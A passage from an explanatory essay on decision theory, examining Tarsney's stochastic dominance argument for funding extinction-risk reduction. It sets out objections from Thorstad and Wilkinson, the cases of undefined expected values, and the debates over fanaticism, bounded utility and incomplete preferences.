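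An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two theories of mind are equally likely. On the generous theory, many kinds of beings have good lives, so the background value is high and the long shot's prize has value. On the strict theory, the background value is lower and the prize is worthless. Under each theory, the background value follows a Laplace distribution with scale b, and the centers of the two distributions are 10b apart.

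If the world's total value turns out to be very low, the strict theory is almost certainly true. In that case the long shot adds nothing, while the safe bet still saves a life. To match the safe bet's chance of reaching these low totals, the long shot needs an overall probability about 11,000 times higher than it would if its success were independent of the theories. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ would rise to about 10⁻¹⁰, and even Todd's estimate would fall short. Dependence in the other direction helps the long shot much less than this hurts it. If the prize is real only on the theory with the lower background, the required probability falls by about half.

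A donor can partly avoid the problem by assuming each answer to the shared question in turn and testing her options under the remaining uncertainty. If the long shot dominates under every answer, it dominates overall. But if the prize is worthless under one of them, as in the example, the simple rule no longer applies and she has to work with the joint distribution of prize and background.

### How large the prize is

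In work from 2023 and 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. A civilization that survives this century still has to survive every later one. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 percent per century, humanity can expect about 99 more centuries, not ten million. At 10 billion lives per century, this reduces the value of preventing extinction now from 10¹⁷ lives to about 10¹².

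A prize of 10¹² lives is small compared with a background range of 10¹⁴, so dominance closely follows expected value and the size of the prize matters again. On the cautious estimate, $3,500 reduces the risk by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is then worth only 0.14 lives. The safe bet has the higher expected value, so no amount of background uncertainty can make risk reduction dominate it. On Todd's estimate, the same money is worth 350 lives, and risk reduction is still the better option.

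Tarsney replies that the risk may not stay constant. We may be living in a "time of perils", after which better technology, greater wisdom and settlements on other planets will make extinction much less likely. He thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis less than a 0.1 percent chance. Far smaller chances are enough to make the expected value large, since even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation.

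That last step doesn't work for stochastic dominance. A one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a vast future would reduce the donor's probability of success by the same factor, leaving it far below any plausible threshold. Thorstad's doubts are therefore a bigger problem for the dominance argument than for the expected value argument. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴, Todd's estimate passes if survival has at least a 1 in 35,000 chance of leading to a vast future. The cautious estimate needs a chance of about 7 percent.

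## When to trust the test, and what to do when it gives no answer

A donor with good estimates for every number may still doubt that her ignorance of ancient animals or distant planets should affect where she donates. Wilkinson develops this doubt into two objections. He accepts stochastic dominance and directs the objections at anyone who also accepts it but refuses to be fanatical.

### The Egyptology and Indology objections

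The Egyptology objection began as an argument against theories that judge the world by its average welfare. On such a theory, having a child improves the world only if the child's life will be better than the average of all lives, so prospective parents might have to study how well the ancient Egyptians lived. An additive theory avoids this, because the child adds the same value however well the Egyptians lived.

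Wilkinson shows that Egypt can matter again once the choice involves risk. The square-root agent described earlier prefers saving one life for certain to a 5 percent chance of saving 100. Suppose every outcome also includes 10,000 good lives in ancient Egypt. Saving one life then raises the square root of the total by about 0.005, while the gamble raises the expected square root by about 0.025. The agent now prefers the gamble, so it has to know about Egypt to make the choice.

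To avoid this, an agent can accept what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. But she might accept it and still refuse some long shot, however large the prize. If she is uncertain enough about Egypt, the long shot dominates once she includes Egypt in the total, so she has to take it. Her choice then still depends on her uncertainty about Egypt, though no longer on what actually happened there.

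The Indology objection is about the Indus Valley civilization, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and which archaeologists know less well than ancient Egypt. Suppose all of a donor's background uncertainty is about this civilization, and years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained.

1. After the research, the background would be a known, fixed amount.
2. By Background Independence, she would then judge the long shot no better than the safe bet, as she does when there is no background at all.
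3. She would reach this judgment whatever amount the research revealed, so she can predict it today.
4. But today she is still uncertain, and stochastic dominance requires her to rank the long shot higher.

Wilkinson calls this ambivalence "deeply irrational". Someone who maximizes expected value avoids both objections, because she ranks the long shot higher before and after the research. Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism.

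### Tarsney's defense of background uncertainty

In the September 2019 version of the paper, Tarsney answers the charge of irrelevance with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who ever exists. Methuselah makes one choice in his life, between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is permissible. He then adds a box that will later produce a random number from a Cauchy distribution centered on zero, with a scale of 10,000. Methuselah will get that many extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative.

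With the box, the gamble dominates the safe option because it gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total. His reason for caution was that the safe option guaranteed him at least 100 happy years. Now it gives him only a 50 percent chance of a total that good, while the gamble gives him about 50.2 percent. Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who has the same uncertainty about all the welfare in the universe. It makes no difference to her whether the years belong to one person or to many, so she should reason as Methuselah does.

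This is a good answer to the Egyptology objection. People who prefer a safe bet to secure some total amount of value cannot also call the rest of the total irrelevant. Another of Tarsney's examples supports this point, although he uses it against a different argument for fanaticism. A black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. One will work only if theory A of physics is true, and the other only if theory B is true. The two theories are equally likely. If A is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. If B is true, we are probably alone. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the spacecraft that works if B is true, since some civilization will then very probably survive whichever theory is true. Anyone who agrees is letting the possible existence of distant civilizations affect the choice.

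The story of Methuselah doesn't answer the Indology objection, because it has the same structure. If Methuselah could read the number before choosing, he might prefer the safe 100 years whatever the number was, and he can predict this before reading it.

A better reply is that the objection needs a background that could be bad without limit. If the background has a worst possible value, the safe bet guarantees a total above that value and the long shot does not, so the long shot cannot dominate. The Indus Valley had a limited number of inhabitants, so uncertainty about them alone cannot produce the reversal unless a single life can be bad without limit. Wilkinson could restate the objection using the whole universe, which has no known upper limit on its size, but principles that seem obvious in finite cases often fail in infinite ones. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines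 the Indology argument and a related one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. According to Tarsney, Russell found that the premises of such arguments become inconsistent when prospects can have infinitely many outcomes.

An agent who maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function never faces a predictable reversal. Her preference under uncertainty averages the preferences she would have after learning each possible background value, so if she prefers the long shot now, she would still prefer it after learning at least some of those values. But she violates Background Independence, since her choice depends on how good the past was. This dependence makes some sense, because someone who wants the world to reach a decent total has a reason to ask how close it already is.

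The objection is still a problem for people who accept Background Independence and reject fanaticism, including anyone whose only rule is stochastic dominance. That person must take the long shot while she is uncertain, but may refuse it once she learns the truth, whatever it is.

### Who has to follow the result

Some donors care only about the difference they make. Their comparison excludes the background, so neither the safe bet nor the long shot dominates and the test gives no answer.

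In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney replies that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make. He also notes that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The difference a donor makes would then be extremely uncertain. If these side effects had the same wide, large-tailed distribution for every option and were independent of the intended effects, they could play the same role as background uncertainty. Dominance depends only on each option's overall probabilities, so even a donor who cares about the difference they make might have to take the long shot.

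Many people hold what the 2020 version calls a "mixed" theory, on which total value is one consideration among several. In the 2019 version, Tarsney argues that the result still applies to them, as long as total value adds to the strength of their reasons. Their other reasons belong mostly in the foreground. Suppose taking the long shot means breaking a promise, and the donor thinks keeping the promise matters as much as saving ten lives. With a background range of 10¹⁴ life equivalents, her threshold is about 10⁻¹³. If the promise mattered as much as a billion lives, the threshold would be 10⁻⁵, but Tarsney thinks only the most extreme moral views give ordinary duties anything like that weight. If she treats the promise as absolute, she never has to break it for a finite prize.

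"Parochial" theories count only a limited part of the world, such as the agent's own life or country. Tarsney thinks that even a purely self-interested person probably has a background with large tails, though a much narrower one. If a government minister counts only her own citizens and her background range is a million life equivalents, she has to give up one life only if the chance of success is above roughly one in a million.

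### When expected values are undefined

Tarsney's theorems compare options whose expected foreground values are finite. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the value of humanity's future may have no expected value. He compares it to the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff is 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third and −4 on the fourth, and later payoffs keep alternating in sign and growing in size. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The sum of this series depends on the order of its terms, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

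A Cauchy distribution also has no expected value. Wilkinson says that if the value of the future has a distribution like this, expected value theory by itself implies that no real option is ever better than any other. He proposes extending the theory to handle such distributions.

Stochastic dominance can rank options without the extension if only the background lacks an expected value. Methuselah's box has a Cauchy distribution, so neither of his options has an expected total, but one still stochastically dominates the other.

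If the problem lies in the foreground, dominance can settle only some choices. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game after every sequence of tosses, so it dominates, even though neither game has an expected value. But neither game dominates or is dominated by a sure payoff of 100.

Efforts to prevent extinction may be among the choices the test leaves unsettled. Suppose that the background has a Cauchy distribution and that success would add a future whose value has an independent Cauchy distribution. Their sum also has a Cauchy distribution, whose scale is the sum of the two scales, so success makes both extremely bad and extremely good totals more likely. At low enough totals, the safe bet therefore has the better chance of reaching the total, however likely the long shot is to succeed and however good the future's central estimate. The long shot has the better chance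 of reaching extremely high totals, so neither option dominates the other.

Infinite worlds raise a similar problem. Tarsney points out that if two options have the same chances of infinite good and infinite bad, we can compare them by their finite outcomes. For example, an option with a 10 percent chance of a value of 11 dominates one with a 10 percent chance of a value of 10, even if both also have a 45 percent chance of infinite good and a 45 percent chance of infinite bad. He concedes that extending the main result to infinite worlds would require a theory of how to compare them, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

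### Dominance as a complete theory

Tarsney's earlier proposal to treat dominance as the whole of rational choice is attractive partly because of how it handles infinite payoffs. If one option has a 1 percent chance of an infinite good, another has a 10 percent chance, and both otherwise yield 10, their expected values are equally infinite, but dominance requires choosing the second. Without background uncertainty, dominance also allows a person to refuse a 1 percent chance of an infinite good when taking it requires a finite sacrifice. Maximizing expected value never allows this. Large-tailed background uncertainty limits when she may refuse. Tarsney calculates that with a Laplace background of scale 1,000, she must be willing to give up slightly more than 10 units for that chance.

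Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls Tarsney's proposal absurd because it leaves two options unranked whenever neither dominates. He would rather keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. He says the unranked options have undefined choiceworthiness, which is not quite Tarsney's view. For Tarsney, an option's choiceworthiness depends on what it actually achieves, and only the ranking of options under uncertainty has gaps. But Sempere is right that these gaps exist, and background uncertainty does not fill all of them.

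The complaint doesn't apply to people who treat dominance as only one requirement among others, but they still need another way to choose when neither option dominates.

### Choosing when neither option dominates

One possible guide is expected value, but Tarsney now thinks that following it without limit is irrational. His argument uses variants of the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with every toss. In this version, with illustrative numbers, the prizes are lives saved:

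| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Blue game | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Double blue game | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

An agent chooses between the blue and double blue games, which use the same coin. If she picks double blue, she will see its result and may then swap it for the green game, played with a new coin. The green game's expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so if she maximizes expected value she will swap any result for it. She knows this in advance, so she chooses the blue game to avoid ending up with green. The blue game is certain to save half as many lives as double blue would have saved if she had kept its result.

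Tarsney constructs a similar trap for every fanatic. He thinks their best defense is that rationality cannot always protect people who face infinitely many possible outcomes. But the trap also weakens the Indology objection, because it gives fanatics the same problem. Before the toss, the agent ranks double blue above green, but she knows she will reverse this ranking however the coin lands.

The philosopher Jacob Barrett makes this kind of point in defense of moderation, his name for rejecting fanaticism. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism refute only certain moderate theories, and that others raise problems that fanatics face too.

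Wilkinson also argues from scale. Suppose someone would give up one life for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize, but would not give up 1,000 lives for the same chance of any prize. Multiplying every payoff in the first choice by 1,000 then reverses her preference, although the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. She could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest sure good for that chance. But Wilkinson shows that there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that she never prefers an astronomical good at the lower probability to a trivial good at the higher one.

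A moderate can reasonably accept the dependence on scale. Tarsney's threshold is also 1,000 times higher for 1,000 lives than for one, because background uncertainty does not grow with the stakes. The choice involving one life and the choice involving 1,000 therefore differ once the rest of the world is included.

Moderation has limits too. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney considers a general form of anti-fanaticism, on which a large enough sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is the principle someone would need in order to dismiss every tiny reduction in extinction risk, because humanity's chance of survival is neither zero nor one. For a short example, suppose that one unit of value counts as a large enough improvement and a probability of one third as a small enough shift. The three states below are equally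 likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Option 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one unit in every state and then takes away four units in one state. The anti-fanatic prefers each option to the one above it, because for her a sure gain of one unit outweighs any loss with a probability of one third. But Option 3 is certain to be worse than Option 0, so her preferences are circular. If she ignores only shifts in probability of one in a million or less, the same argument takes a million states and a million steps. Tarsney admits such a long cycle would be hard to exploit, but he still thinks circular preferences are unacceptable.

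A bounded utility function avoids the circle, but it doesn't always favor the safe bet. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world's expected utility may already be close to the upper limit, so saving one more life adds almost nothing. A tiny reduction in extinction risk can then be worth more than saving that life.

Tarsney's 2026 position lies between the two extremes. On this view, a rational person may maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value, so she may be very bold or very cautious. She may also have incomplete preferences, which leave some choices between safe bets and long shots undecided. Whether incomplete preferences are rational is disputed, and Tarsney has a forthcoming paper with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.

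Someone with incomplete preferences still has to make her choices fit together. Suppose a donor can either save one life and cure someone's headache, or take a long shot whose chance of success is too small for it to dominate the first option. She has no preference, so she may choose either, and she pledges her money to the long shot. She then gets a chance to redirect her pledge to saving one life without curing the headache. Considered alone, accepting would be permissible, but it would leave her with less than she turned down at the start. Tarsney's rule is that when she chooses the long shot, she must also intend to refuse the later offer.
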